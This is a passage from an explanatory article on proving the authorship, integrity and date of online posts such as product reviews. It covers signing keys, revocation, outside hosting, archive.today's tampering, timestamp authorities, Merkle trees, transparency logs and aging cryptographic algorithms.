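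The plugin's other defences do not prevent this forgery. The forged signature matches the public key in DNS because the host signed with the genuine private key. An extra signature designed to resist quantum computers doesn't help, since its private key is in the same file. *ArchivioMD* counts these two signing keys among seven independent "trust anchors", although anyone who copies the file gets both. The note's full remedy is a hardware security module, a more powerful version of the token, but it can't be used on shared hosting. Even with a module, a host that controls the server might be able to send it altered text to sign.

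Other people can also read the file. Managed-WP (2026), a company that sells WordPress security, describes a flaw in an unrelated plugin, Code Explorer, that lets an attacker with stolen administrator credentials download wp-config.php.

ArchivioID lets authors sign with a key that the server never has. An editor copies the article's hash from WordPress, signs it with a PGP key on another computer (an offline laptop in one of the note's scenarios), and uploads the signature file. This fixes the worst of the problem, because the host can no longer forge the editor's signature.

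The host may still be able to trick the editor into signing the wrong text, because the server supplies the hash and nobody can tell by looking at a hash which article it represents. The host could alter the article and then offer the new hash for signing. *ArchivioMD* relies on a daily check that flags posts whose hash no longer matches the signed one. That check runs on the same server, so a hostile host could disable it, and it cannot protect a first signature because there is no earlier hash to compare. It would be safer for the editor to compute the hash on the laptop from the original draft. The signature would still not cover link addresses, because the plugin's canonical form omits them.

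ArchivioID also offers signing in the browser, and its designers say the private key never reaches the server. But the server supplies the signing code, so a hostile host could send a version that copies the key or signs different text. Few authors would inspect the code before each use.

Readers also have to watch for key substitution. The host controls the site's "verified" badge and can display it on an altered article, even if the site's rules require signatures from several editors. The plugin's browser extension runs its own check, but it gets the list of signatures from the website and then fetches the matching public keys from keys.openpgp.org. The host could upload its own key there and list a signature made with it. *Signed Posts*, the plugin that has authors sign their posts in a separate program, has a similar weakness because it looks up the address of the author's key in a profile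 stored on the site.

Signing on another machine therefore solves the problem if editors hash their own drafts and readers already know the editor's key fingerprint. Readers must also know that the editor signs every article. Otherwise, the host can remove the editor's signature and leave only the site's.

### When a key is lost, stolen or replaced

Authors who hold their own keys also have to keep them safe, because no support team can restore a private key that only its owner had. By comparison, PyPI resolved 2,221 account recovery requests in 2025.

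In OpenPGP, an owner retires a key by publishing a revocation, a permanent statement signed with the key itself. Gallagher and Gillmor propose clearer rules for different situations:

- **Retirement.** The owner publishes a "soft" revocation. Signatures dated before it remain valid.
- **Theft.** The owner publishes a "hard" revocation. Software must reject all the key's signatures, including those dated before the theft.
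- **Loss.** The owner can no longer sign a revocation and has to publish one prepared in advance. Without it, the owner can only warn people by other means.

A prepared revocation should not state a reason, because the owner cannot know in advance what will go wrong. Software treats a revocation without a reason as hard, which means it also rejects signatures made before the revocation. An author who has only forgotten a passphrase and publishes the prepared revocation therefore invalidates the signatures on years of genuine posts.

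Rejecting a stolen key's older signatures makes sense because the signer chooses the date in a signature. Suppose a thief copies Ana's key on 10 November, signs a one-star review, and dates it 3 November, the day of her real review. Both signatures are valid, and nothing in them shows which is hers. The OpenPGP standard treats all signatures from a compromised key as "suspect".

A third party's timestamp from 3 November would support Ana's real review, because the thief could not get one for a day that had already passed. Readers would also need to know when the theft happened, and a key's owner may not notice it for months. Software that follows the strict rule would still reject the review, so a person would have to weigh the timestamp. Dishonest authors can also exploit the uncertainty by blaming a thief for a post they regret.

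Backdating can cause trouble even when no key has been stolen. Gallagher and Gillmor give the example of someone who temporarily takes over the address chairperson@example.com. The new chair could impersonate the previous one by backdating a signature.

Revocations protect only readers who see them. Anyone who supplies a public key can strip the revocation from it, and the key will look valid again, so Ana should publish the revocation in several places. She can also limit the damage from a stolen key by keeping a main key offline and using it to authorise a separate key for everyday signing. If someone steals the everyday key, she can revoke it with the main key and authorise another.

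Replacing a key requires evidence that the same person controls the new one. *OpenPGP Key Replacement* (Shaw and Gallagher, 2026) requires the old and new keys to point to each other before software treats them as equivalent. Otherwise, anyone could create a key and present it as Ana's replacement. But a thief with the old key could create both pointers, so revoking the old key as stolen cancels the link. Ana then has to introduce her new key through her website or other accounts, as if she were starting again.

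A did:web identifier stays the same when its owner changes the key in the file. Ana should keep the old public key available, with the dates when she used it, so that readers can check her earlier posts. ArchivioMD does not yet automate the switch to a new key. Its technical note lists as future work a publicly logged statement that names the new key and is signed with the old one.

### Pseudonyms

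Authors can sign all their work with one key without revealing their legal names. Shaw and Gallagher define an identity as any identifying label, such as an email address or a "real name", and OpenPGP keys need not include a name. A reviewer can sign as "KettleFan" with the same key for ten years. An impostor who opens another KettleFan account cannot sign with that key, so readers can judge the original reviewer by the reviews signed with it.

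Readers benefit from this only if they remember the key. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* makes a similar point about a hacked Python project. If the project had used attestations, people whose software had recorded them would have noticed something odd about the malicious releases. Remembering a key does not help a reader who received a substitute key the first time.

A stable key does not show that KettleFan is one person, because several people can share the key or its owner can sell it. One person can also run fifty pseudonyms, each with its own key. Losing the key is more serious for a pseudonymous author, who cannot show a passport to reclaim the name. An author who linked the name to other accounts while the key still worked can use those accounts to reclaim it.

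The same links can expose the author. If KettleFan uses that key to sign even one post under a legal name, every pseudonymous review signed with it becomes traceable to that person. An institution's certificate may contain the legal name, and a domain registrar may have payment details. ArchivioID's public proof pages show the time of each signature to the second, which could help someone match a pseudonym to a person's daily routine.

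## Hosting the signed copy where the platform cannot change it

Ana's signature protects her kettle review only while readers can find the signature. Suppose 200 of the shop's 10,000 reviews were signed, and the shop altered four of the signed ones and removed their signatures. Only four of the 9,804 reviews that are now unsigned were ever signed, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of tampering.

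A signed copy on an outside host avoids this problem, as long as the host keeps the copy and lets people download it. Ana therefore needs to know who could delete the copy or block access to it, what hosting it costs, and how long it is likely to last.

### How quickly web pages disappear

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looks at all 5.4 million addresses that Pew sampled from 2013 to 2023. About a quarter were dead. About one in ten of all the addresses had neither a live page nor a copy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. Another 18% were still online but had never been saved there.

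Individual posts tend to disappear sooner than home pages. Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, checked 27.3 million addresses that the Wayback Machine had first saved between 1996 and 2021. Only 35.3% still worked in 2023, and 36% of the domains no longer existed. Among the pages that had died, the median lifespan was 8.8 years for home pages and 1.3 years for pages deeper in a site. These medians leave out pages that still worked, so they understate how long a typical page lasts.

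Posts on platforms disappear too. infoDOCKET (2024) quotes a finding that nearly one in five tweets was no longer publicly visible a few months after being posted. In 60% of these cases the whole account had been made private, suspended or deleted, and in the rest the account holder had deleted the tweet. A missing post is therefore weak evidence of censorship. If the author still displays a signed copy elsewhere, readers at least know that the author did not mean to withdraw the post.

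### Places to keep a signed copy

| Where the copy is | Who can change or delete it | Who else can block access | Usual cost | Why it tends to disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author's own domain | The author and the hosting company | The domain registrar and internet providers | A yearly domain fee, and often a hosting fee | The author stops paying or reorganises the site |
| A code repository, such as one on GitHub | The author and the company | Internet providers | Usually free | The company closes the account or changes its terms |
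| IPFS, a network that finds files by their hash | Anyone who stores a copy can delete that copy, but a changed file has a different address | Internet providers, and websites that fetch IPFS files for readers | Free on the author's own computer, often a fee elsewhere | The last person storing it stops |
| A public web archive | The archive's operator, and sometimes the owner of the saved site | Internet providers | Usually free | The archive closes or agrees to remove the page |

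Members of the IndieWeb community keep their originals on their own websites and send copies to platforms. *POSSE*, the community's page on this practice, explains the name as "Publish (on your) Own Site, Syndicate Elsewhere". Ana would publish her signed record at anaruiz.example, post the same review on the shop's site, and link back to her own copy if the shop allowed it. Because she controls the domain, she can change hosting companies and keep the same address.

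POSSE doesn't require signatures, so Ana has to add her own. Owners of personal sites also break their own links. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) describes a school in Tehran whose website lost its older contents when it moved to a new domain, and argues that site owners should archive their pages as part of ordinary maintenance.

A code repository keeps earlier versions of every file. Git, the software behind most repositories, identifies each version by a hash computed from its files and the previous version's hash. Changing an old review therefore changes every later hash, but only someone who had saved a hash or a copy beforehand would notice. Most repositories still use SHA-1, which NIST no longer allows for signatures, so Ana should rely on her own signature. Repositories can also disappear. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) estimates that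 papers on the preprint site arXiv contain four to six million links to datasets and software, and that about a fifth of them will probably fail within three to five years.

Several hosts are safer than one. If each of three hosts had a 38% chance of losing Ana's record within ten years, and they failed independently, the chance of losing all three copies would be 0.38 × 0.38 × 0.38, or about 5%. But hosts often fail for a shared reason. If Ana pays for all three with the same bank card, they may all close her accounts when the card expires. A friend's website or a library is a better third host than a second account with a company she already uses. Some networks make records easier to move or copy. Bluesky users can move a whole account to another host, and some review projects let anyone download all the project's reviews.

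Extra copies are much more useful when they are signed. If one of three unsigned copies differs from the other two, the reader has to guess which version is right, because the two that match may both be wrong. A signature check identifies the unaltered copy even if all the others have been changed.

### Addresses that contain a hash

An ordinary web address, such as anaruiz.example/reviews/kettle-2.json, identifies a server and a file on it. Whoever controls the server decides which bytes to send. An encrypted connection stops other people from changing those bytes on the way, but the server can send a different review from the same address tomorrow.

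IPFS, short for InterPlanetary File System, puts the hash of the content in the address. A small file containing only "abc" has this address:

`bafkreif2pall7dybz7vecqka3zo24irdwabwdi4wc55jznaq75q7eaavvu`

The initial "b" means that the rest is in base 32, which writes bytes as letters and digits. The remaining 58 characters encode 36 bytes. The first four bytes give the address version, data type, hash function and digest length. The other 32 bytes are the SHA-256 digest of "abc", which begins ba7816bf in hexadecimal.

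1. The reader's software extracts the digest from the address.
2. It asks the network which computers have the matching data, and downloads it from one of them.
3. It hashes the data and compares the result with the digest.
4. If they differ, it discards the data and tries another computer.

The reader can therefore accept the file from a stranger. Ana's 192-byte record fits in a single block, as "abc" does. IPFS splits larger files into many blocks and puts the top hash of a tree of hashes in the address, so that hash differs from the SHA-256 digest of the whole file.

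The automatic check works only if the reader's own device does it. Many people open IPFS files through a gateway, an ordinary website that fetches the file for them. Their browsers normally don't hash the file they receive, so a dishonest gateway operator could send a different one.

A matching hash also doesn't identify the author. The shop could store an altered review on IPFS, get a valid address for it, and link to that address. Checking Ana's signature would expose the forgery. Her review gets a new address each time she edits it, so she needs a page on her own domain that points to the current one.

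Computers on the IPFS network may delete files they have downloaded unless the computers' owners "pin" the files, or mark them to be kept. To keep the record available, Ana has to keep her own computer running or find someone else to pin it, often for a fee. She can get much of the benefit without IPFS by putting the digest in an ordinary file name and publishing that name in several places, but readers then have to check the file against the digest themselves.

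### How archive.today's operator altered saved pages

Archive.today is a free service that has saved web pages on request since 2012. Nobody has publicly established who runs it. In August 2023, the Finnish blogger Jani Patokallio posted on his blog, Gyrovague, about who founded the service and how it is funded. News reports cited the post in late 2025, after the FBI subpoenaed a domain registrar to find out who owned archive.today.

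In January 2026, archive.today began using its visitors' browsers to attack the blog Gyrovague. Hidden code in its bot-check page made each visitor's browser send the blog a request every 300 milliseconds, according to heise online's *Archive.today*. This is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which tries to overwhelm a website with traffic from many computers.

English Wikipedia linked to archive.today about 695,000 times, across some 400,000 pages. On 7 February, editors opened a formal discussion about what to do. The main objection to removing the links was that many sources survived only in that archive, according to Mitchsavl's article in Wikipedia's own newspaper, *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*.

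On 18 February, evidence emerged that archive.today's operator had also changed saved pages. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack* describes snapshots of someone else's blog post in which Patokallio's name had replaced "Nora", an alias of the operator, so that he appeared to have written comments there. The original name later reappeared in the snapshots.

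The discussion closed on 20 February, after more than 200 editors took part. They agreed to stop using archive.today, remove the existing links and eventually blacklist the site. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports that editors could delete an archive link if the original page still worked, or replace it with one to another archive. An estimated 15% of the links had no replacement. French Wikipedia also blacklisted the service, but an administrator declined to blacklist it on all Wikimedia projects without a wider discussion.

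In the comments under Mitchsavl's article, one editor objected that a single case in unusual circumstances did not show that the operator tampered with archives in general. Mitchsavl replied that the operator had a history of malicious practices, citing Wikipedia's earlier discussions of the site. Mitchsavl had already warned another critic of the ban that the operator could alter large parts of the archive with an automated tool. Most saved pages are probably intact, but a reader who needs a particular page cannot tell whether that page is intact.

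With an unsigned copy on an outside host, the reader therefore has to trust the host instead of the platform. If the comments attributed to Patokallio had required his signature, archive.today's operator could not have produced it. Readers could still use archive.today's copies if the people who wrote the saved pages had signed them, because any alteration would make the signature check fail.

The owner of a saved site may also be able to change an archive's copy. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, saved their own test pages in eight archives, including the Wayback Machine, and could later alter the saved pages at seven of them. They could not do so at Archive.today because it removes working code from the pages it saves, though this does not stop its own operator from changing them. All eight were vulnerable to at least one method of making a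 saved page differ from what ordinary visitors saw. Perma.cc, run by Harvard's library innovation lab, released patches after the researchers reported the problem.

An archived copy of the shop's page is imperfect evidence of what the shop showed its customers, because the shop could have served the archive a false page. If the archive signs its captures, readers can detect later changes to them, but they still can't tell whether the page was false when the archive captured it.

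Platforms can also keep archives out. In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Mark Graham of the Wayback Machine discusses reports that Reddit, The Guardian and The New York Times were limiting or blocking the archive's access, largely because they feared that AI companies would collect their content from it. By June, more than 340 local news outlets had restricted the Internet Archive, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026).

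Ana can avoid that obstacle by asking an archive to save the signed record from her own domain. Archives rewrite links in the web pages they save, which changes the bytes, so she should have the archive save the separate record file. She should also check that the downloaded copy still verifies, and she shouldn't rely on one archive. CJR's *The organization that safeguards the internet's history is under attack* (2024) reports that a DDoS attack took the Internet Archive offline in October 2024 and that many of its services were still unavailable a week later.

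### How readers find the outside copy

The simplest way to lead readers from each platform copy to the original is to put a link in the post. IndieWeb recommends short permanent links for this. Some platforms make linking easy. The programming site DEV Community lets authors give a "canonical URL" for posts that first appeared elsewhere, as Barker describes in *Syndication*.

Other platforms remove links or ban whole domains, as English Wikipedia decided to do with archive.today. On The_Donald, the Reddit forum whose members caught Huffman's edits, moderation bots blocked direct links to certain news sites. A hostile platform could also keep the link but change its destination to a forged copy, so the reader needs to get Ana's key from another source.

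If the site doesn't allow links, a few characters of plain text can replace them. *What the heck are the references at the end of my posts?* explains codes such as "(werd.io s/3Nb4L)", which its author adds to posts on Twitter and Facebook. Readers can search for the code, or put a slash between its two parts to make a web address. A platform that edits posts can also delete the code, but it would have to recognise it first.

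A link in Ana's profile covers all her reviews and stays up if the shop removes links from individual posts. It disappears if the shop closes her account, which is when readers are most likely to need it.

Search engines are harder for the shop to control. A reader can search for an unusual phrase from the review and may find Ana's copy. The search fails if the shop has rewritten that phrase, or if the search engine lists only the shop's better-known page. Some companies run both a platform and a search engine, as Google does with YouTube and Google Search.

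A browser extension could look for signed copies automatically. If Ana named each record after the hash of the review's address on the shop's site, the extension could work out where to find it on her domain. The extension would still need a trustworthy list that connects her shop account to that domain. The shop could break the extension by redesigning its pages, and readers could not install it in the shop's phone app. If the extension looked up every review in a central directory, the directory's operator would learn what people were reading.

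A platform can leave every link in place but show the post to fewer people. *Testing out some integrations for WordPress and Mastodon* repeats a complaint among bloggers that Facebook gave less prominence to posts sent from their own sites, though the evidence was anecdotal. Ana can reach regular readers through an email newsletter or a feed they subscribe to directly. Someone who first sees her review after the shop has altered it and removed every link has little reason to suspect that another copy exists.

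### Legal risks for authors who host their own criticism

Ana is responsible for what she writes wherever it appears, but hosting it herself changes who receives the complaints. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects the shop from liability for its customers' reviews, but it doesn't protect Ana from liability for her own. It would usually protect her from liability for a reader's defamatory comment on her site, whereas many other countries protect hosts only until they learn of illegal content.

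A kettle maker that objects to a review on the shop's site will often complain to the shop. If the review is on Ana's domain, the maker may write to her or to her hosting company. In January 2026, for example, "Nora" complained to Patokallio's hosting company, Automattic, under European data protection law, alleging that his 2023 post contained extensive personal data and was defamatory in tone. Automattic read his rebuttal and left the post up. A host with fewer lawyers might have taken it down to avoid trouble.

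Many countries allow truth and honest opinion as defences to defamation, but even an author who wins can face large legal bills. Writing "boils fast" is unlikely to cause Ana trouble, but "the maker knew that the lids crack" is a factual accusation that she might have to prove. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that forbid honest reviews, but a business can still sue for defamation. European data protection law can also apply if Ana names a shop assistant on a public website.

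In England, the one-year period for a defamation claim normally runs from first publication. If Ana republishes an old review in a materially different way, she may start a new period, so putting both copies online at the same time is safer.

If a court orders Ana to remove a signed review, she can delete the copies she controls, but she may not be able to recall those on IPFS, in archives or on other people's computers, so she should check serious accusations before distributing a signed copy widely. If she gets something wrong, she can publish a signed correction, but people who have the original may never see it.

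## Proving when a post was published and which version came first

Ana's review is dated 3 November 2026, but she supplied that date herself. Suppose the kettle maker recalls the kettle on 1 December because its lids crack. The next day, Ana could write a warning about the lid, enter 3 November in the time field and sign the record, and the signature would pass every check. Her computer's clock is no better evidence, because she can set it to any date. Git dates have the same weakness because Git takes the date of each saved version from the author's computer, although *ArchivioMD* counts these dates as independent evidence.

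A timestamp from a third party shows that a text's hash existed by a certain time, so the text must be at least that old. It doesn't show who wrote the text or whether anyone else could read it then. Todd, a Bitcoin developer, points out that a person can timestamp two conflicting versions of a chat log and later produce whichever one helps. Ana could likewise privately timestamp five reviews, one for each rating from one to five stars, and publish the most convenient one a year later.

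Ana can also prove that her review is no older than she claims. If she copies the hash of the latest Bitcoin block into her record before signing it, she must have signed it after that block appeared, because nobody could have predicted the hash.

### Timestamp authorities

A timestamp authority is a service that signs statements about when it received a hash. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the usual procedure, also known as RFC 3161:

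1. Ana's software hashes her signature and sends the digest to the authority, along with a large random number.
2. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs everything with a key that it uses only for timestamps, and returns the result, called a token.
3. Ana's software checks the digest, the random number and the authority's signature, then saves the token beside her review.
4. A reader later hashes Ana's signature again and checks that the token contains the same digest and a valid signature from the authority.

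The authority never sees the review, and the token does not name Ana. The token covers her signature as well as her text, so if she later revokes her key, the token shows that she signed the review before revoking it. But a thief who has the key can publish a backdated revocation to discredit her genuine reviews, as Todd notes. A timestamp on the revocation would at least show when it first appeared.

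Timestamp tokens can show which of two posts came first only if their times differ by more than the combined margin of error. If two authorities are each accurate to within one second, the times must differ by more than two seconds.

The reader has to trust the authority, because a dishonest employee, or a thief who has copied its key, could issue a token with last year's date. Adams and colleagues warn that after such a theft, nobody can trust any token signed with that key, though the authority's records may help separate real tokens from false ones. They suggest getting tokens from two authorities. The second should be in another country, because a government may be able to force domestic authorities to issue false tokens, as *ArchivioMD* warns.

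Authors should also check that they received a token. The ArchivioMD plugin requests timestamps through WordPress's task scheduler, and if the scheduler is off, the request fails silently. The article still has a valid signature, but nobody can later get a genuine timestamp for the day it was published.

### Merkle trees

Timestamping services and public logs often handle millions of records, and a Merkle tree lets them commit to them all with one hash. For eight records, A to H, the software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one top hash remains. In this example, "AB" is the hash that covers A and B, and so on.

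To prove that C is in the tree, the operator supplies three hashes: D, AB and EFGH.

1. The reader hashes record C, joins the result to D and hashes the pair to get CD.
2. The reader joins AB to CD and hashes them to get ABCD.
3. The reader joins ABCD to EFGH, hashes them, and compares the result with the published top hash.

The three supplied hashes form an inclusion proof. If someone had changed C, the final result would differ from the top hash. Each doubling of the tree adds only one hash to the proof:

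| Records in the tree | Hashes in the proof | Size with SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1,073,741,824 | 30 | 960 bytes |

Without a tree, a reader checking one record among a million would have to download all the hashes, about 34 megabytes. Many logs put one byte in front of each record and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off two joined hashes as a record. Bluesky stores each user's posts in a variant of this tree.

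### Anchoring a hash in Bitcoin

Bitcoin is a public ledger to which a network of computers adds a block of transactions about every ten minutes. To rewrite an old block, an attacker would have to redo the computing work for that block and every later one. Todd's free service, OpenTimestamps, uses the ledger to date files:

1. Ana's software hashes her signed record, mixes in some random bytes, and sends the result to two public servers.
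2. Each server combines the hashes that arrive within the same second into a Merkle tree.
3. The server later puts a hash that covers many such trees into a single Bitcoin transaction.
4. A block takes in the transaction. The block's own Merkle tree connects it to an 80-byte header, which contains a time.
5. After a few hours, Ana downloads the complete path from her record to the header.

A reader recalculates the path and looks up the header's time. In one of Todd's examples, the text "Hello World!" leads to block 358,391, from 28 May 2015. The path through that block's tree has 11 neighbouring hashes, enough for 2,048 transactions.

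The servers cannot fake a date, but Ana depends on at least one of them to keep the complete path available until she has downloaded it. The reader has to trust that nobody has rewritten the Bitcoin ledger, and needs a reliable copy of it. Todd therefore instructs the reader to run Bitcoin's own software. Looking up the header on a website is easier, but requires trusting the website.

Block times are also imprecise. Todd considers them very likely to be accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certain to be accurate to within a day. They can show that Ana warned about the lid weeks before the recall, but not which of two reviewers warned about it first on the same afternoon.

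Todd has used the service to timestamp the Internet Archive's 750 million files, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*. If archive.today had timestamped its saved pages this way, its operator could still have inserted Patokallio's name, but the altered pages would have had no timestamps from before the dispute.

### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list that its operator should only ever add to. The best-known log for signatures is Rekor, part of Sigstore, a project that provides free tools for signing software. The ArchivioMD plugin can send records to Rekor.

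1. Ana's software uploads her record's hash, her signature and her public key.
2. Rekor adds them to its Merkle tree, together with other entries that arrived at about the same time.
3. Rekor signs the tree's new size and top hash, which together make a checkpoint, and returns an inclusion proof.
4. Ana saves the proof and the checkpoint, so that readers can check them without contacting Rekor.

A log's public entries can expose the trick with five private reviews. If readers accept only logged reviews, Ana has to log all five, and anyone can see five entries under her key. A thief who signs reviews with her key also has to log them, which gives Ana a chance to notice. With Sigstore's log, Rekor, she would need to run a monitoring program, because the new version no longer has a search index (*Rekor v2 GA*).

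Rekor v2, released in October 2025, no longer returns signed times. It shows the order of entries, but a separate timestamp authority has to supply the date. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that uses the new log only if a timestamp authority is also available. *ArchivioMD* counts Rekor's time as a second, independent timestamp, but this doesn't work for entries in the new version.

Sigstore plans to replace its log periodically and freeze the old one, so it advises people to store the inclusion proof with the signature.

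| Method | Who supplies the time | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | One organisation | Seconds | The organisation, or a thief with its key, can backdate |
| OpenTimestamps | The Bitcoin network | Hours | The servers may disappear before the author has the full proof |
| Rekor v2 | A separate timestamp authority | Seconds | The log's operator may show people different lists |

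### Split views and witnesses

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in a tree, but a consistency proof is needed to show that the operator has not changed older records. Suppose a log had six records yesterday, A to F, and has eight today, with G and H added. Yesterday's top hash came from joining the hashes ABCD and EF. Today's comes from joining ABCD and EFGH, which is the hash of EF joined to GH. The operator supplies ABCD, EF and GH, and the reader calculates both top hashes from them. If the operator had replaced C overnight, today's ABCD would differ from yesterday's, and no three hashes would produce both top hashes.

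A dishonest operator can still keep two logs, showing Ana one that contains her two-star update and everyone else one that doesn't. Each log would only grow, so both would pass their consistency proofs. To expose this split view, Ana and a reader have to compare top hashes for the same number of records. Strangers rarely do that, so independent servers called witnesses compare the hashes for them.

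A witness stores the latest size and top hash it has approved. Docs.rs' *siglog 0.1.0*, the documentation for a small log program, gives the example of a log that has grown from 100 to 123 entries. The log sends the witness its new checkpoint, the old size and a consistency proof. An honest witness adds its own signature to the checkpoint only if the proof matches the stored top hash, so it will not sign two conflicting lists.

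Readers then accept a checkpoint only if at least k of the n witnesses have signed it. A dishonest operator needs k signatures for each of two lists, or 2k in total. Honest witnesses sign at most one list, but dishonest ones can sign both, so the operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses. If readers require two signatures out of three, one dishonest witness is enough. If they require four out of five, the operator needs three, but readers can't accept new checkpoints whenever two witnesses are offline.

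Witnesses check only that new entries have been added to the log without changing or removing earlier ones. They don't read the reviews, so a false review gets into the log as easily as a true one. Rekor's new version came out without witnessing, which Sigstore listed as a change in a release that November.

### Linking versions

In January, the lid of Ana's kettle cracks and she lowers her rating to two stars. She signs a new record that includes the hash of the old one:

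`"previous":"h1","rating":2, ... "version":2`

Here h1 is the SHA-256 digest of version 1, so anyone who has version 2 can check whether a supposed version 1 is genuine. The shop can't invent a harsher first version, and Ana can't deny that she once gave four stars. A timestamp on version 2 also shows that version 1 existed by then, because version 2 could not contain the hash of a record that did not exist yet. To withdraw the review, Ana can sign a third version that marks it as withdrawn.

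The chain doesn't reveal when the latest version is missing. A host that prefers the four-star rating could keep serving version 1, whose signature and timestamp would still be valid. A reader can ask several hosts and take the version with the highest number, which works if at least one of them is honest and up to date.

Ana can also sign a list of all her reviews with their current version numbers, and give the list an expiry date. If each list is valid for ten days, a host can present an old one as current for ten days at most, but Ana has to sign a new list every week or so. If she goes on a long holiday and the list expires, readers can't tell whether she stopped signing or a host is withholding a newer list.

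Logging every version gives readers another way to detect that the host is hiding version 2, because the log still contains an entry for it. Readers can also use the log to detect a dishonest author. Ana could sign two different second versions, both linked to version 1, and show them to different audiences. Both would be valid, but anyone who checked the log would find entries for both.

If the shop's page matches an earlier version in the chain, the shop may have an outdated copy. Showing that the shop itself changed the words is harder.

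### When algorithms age

Someone might need Ana's review in 2036, perhaps for a lawsuit about the lids. By then, it may be possible to calculate her private key from her public key and forge reviews dated 2026. But an honest timestamping service wouldn't backdate a forgery, so old timestamps can keep her signature convincing after its algorithm has failed.

RSA weakens gradually as people get better at factoring large numbers. In 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit RSA challenge number, and experts now consider 1,024-bit keys too short. The 2,048-bit keys in common use are much harder to factor.

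On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a potentially more serious problem. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public but plan to move their own systems to newer methods in the first half of 2027. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

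The statement names no algorithm, so experts have looked for clues in an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued three days earlier. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the one behind Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Latacora (2026) agrees that this is probable in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026*.

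Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure of Valsorda's reading. It rests partly on the advisory still accepting a larger curve and RSA for some purposes, but the NSA already recommended both in earlier guidance. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a broader warning about anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves from Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. An Axios story that interstice (2026) copied to the forum LessWrong reports that the AI companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

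The shop almost certainly can't forge Ana's Ed25519 signature today, but she shouldn't rely on it alone for ten years. The companies are also keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret, so if Ed25519 fails, readers may not know how old a timestamp has to be to predate the first practical attack. A signature with a timestamp from 2024 would be easier to defend than one from November 2026.

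Timestamps age as well, because authorities often sign tokens with RSA or elliptic curves. Adams and colleagues therefore recommend timestamping old tokens again:

1. While the old algorithm is still sound, someone collects the review, its signature, the old token and the records needed to check them.
2. They hash the whole collection with a strong hash function and get a token from an authority that signs with a newer algorithm.
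3. A future reader checks the newest token first, then works backwards. Each older algorithm must still have been sound when the next token was issued.

A library or a reader could do this after Ana's death, because it doesn't require her private key. They would need to hash the original files again, not just the old digest, because if the old hash function fails, someone could swap in a different text with the same digest.

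The path in an OpenTimestamps proof consists of hashes, so breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would not let anyone forge it. Such a break could still harm Bitcoin, because its users prove ownership of their coins with elliptic-curve signatures.

### Larger signatures for the long term

Ana can also sign with a post-quantum method. NIST standardised ML-DSA and SLH-DSA in 2024, and each comes in several sizes:

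| Method | Public key | Signature | What its security depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | Elliptic curves |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | Problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Lattices |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | Hash functions |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 32 bytes | 17,088 bytes | Hash functions |

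The smallest ML-DSA signature is almost 13 times the size of Ana's 192-byte review, and the smallest SLH-DSA signature is about 41 times. The extra size hardly matters for one person's website, but for a million reviews, the signatures would take up 64 megabytes with Ed25519, 2.4 gigabytes with ML-DSA-44, and 7.9 gigabytes with SLH-DSA-128s. An author with many reviews can save space by putting 1,024 of them in a Merkle tree and signing the top hash once. Each review then needs only a 320-byte inclusion proof and a copy of the shared signature. Signing with SLH-DSA is also slow, taking 200 to 600 milliseconds in the ArchivioMD plugin, but few authors would notice.

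New signature methods can fail too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers used an AI model in July 2026 to significantly weaken HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems. In December, Anthropic also published a faster attack on lattice problems, but Latacora notes that it is faster only on problems much larger than those that ML-DSA relies on.

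SLH-DSA is the more cautious choice for a record that has to last decades, because its security depends only on hash functions, which Ana's timestamps already rely on. She can sign with both Ed25519 and SLH-DSA, which the ArchivioMD plugin supports. Older software can then check the Ed25519 signature, but readers who want the extra protection need to require both signatures, because otherwise a forger who has broken Ed25519 could leave out the SLH-DSA signature.

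### The case against permanent proof

Strong evidence of what someone wrote can also help thieves and blackmailers. Mail servers sign outgoing messages with a system called DKIM so the receiving server can detect forged senders. Anyone who later steals the messages can use those signatures to prove they are genuine.

In 2020, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that Google should change its DKIM keys regularly and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then forge an old Google signature, so the signature on a stolen email from that period would no longer prove that the email was authentic. Spam filtering would not suffer, because the receiving server would have checked the message years earlier.

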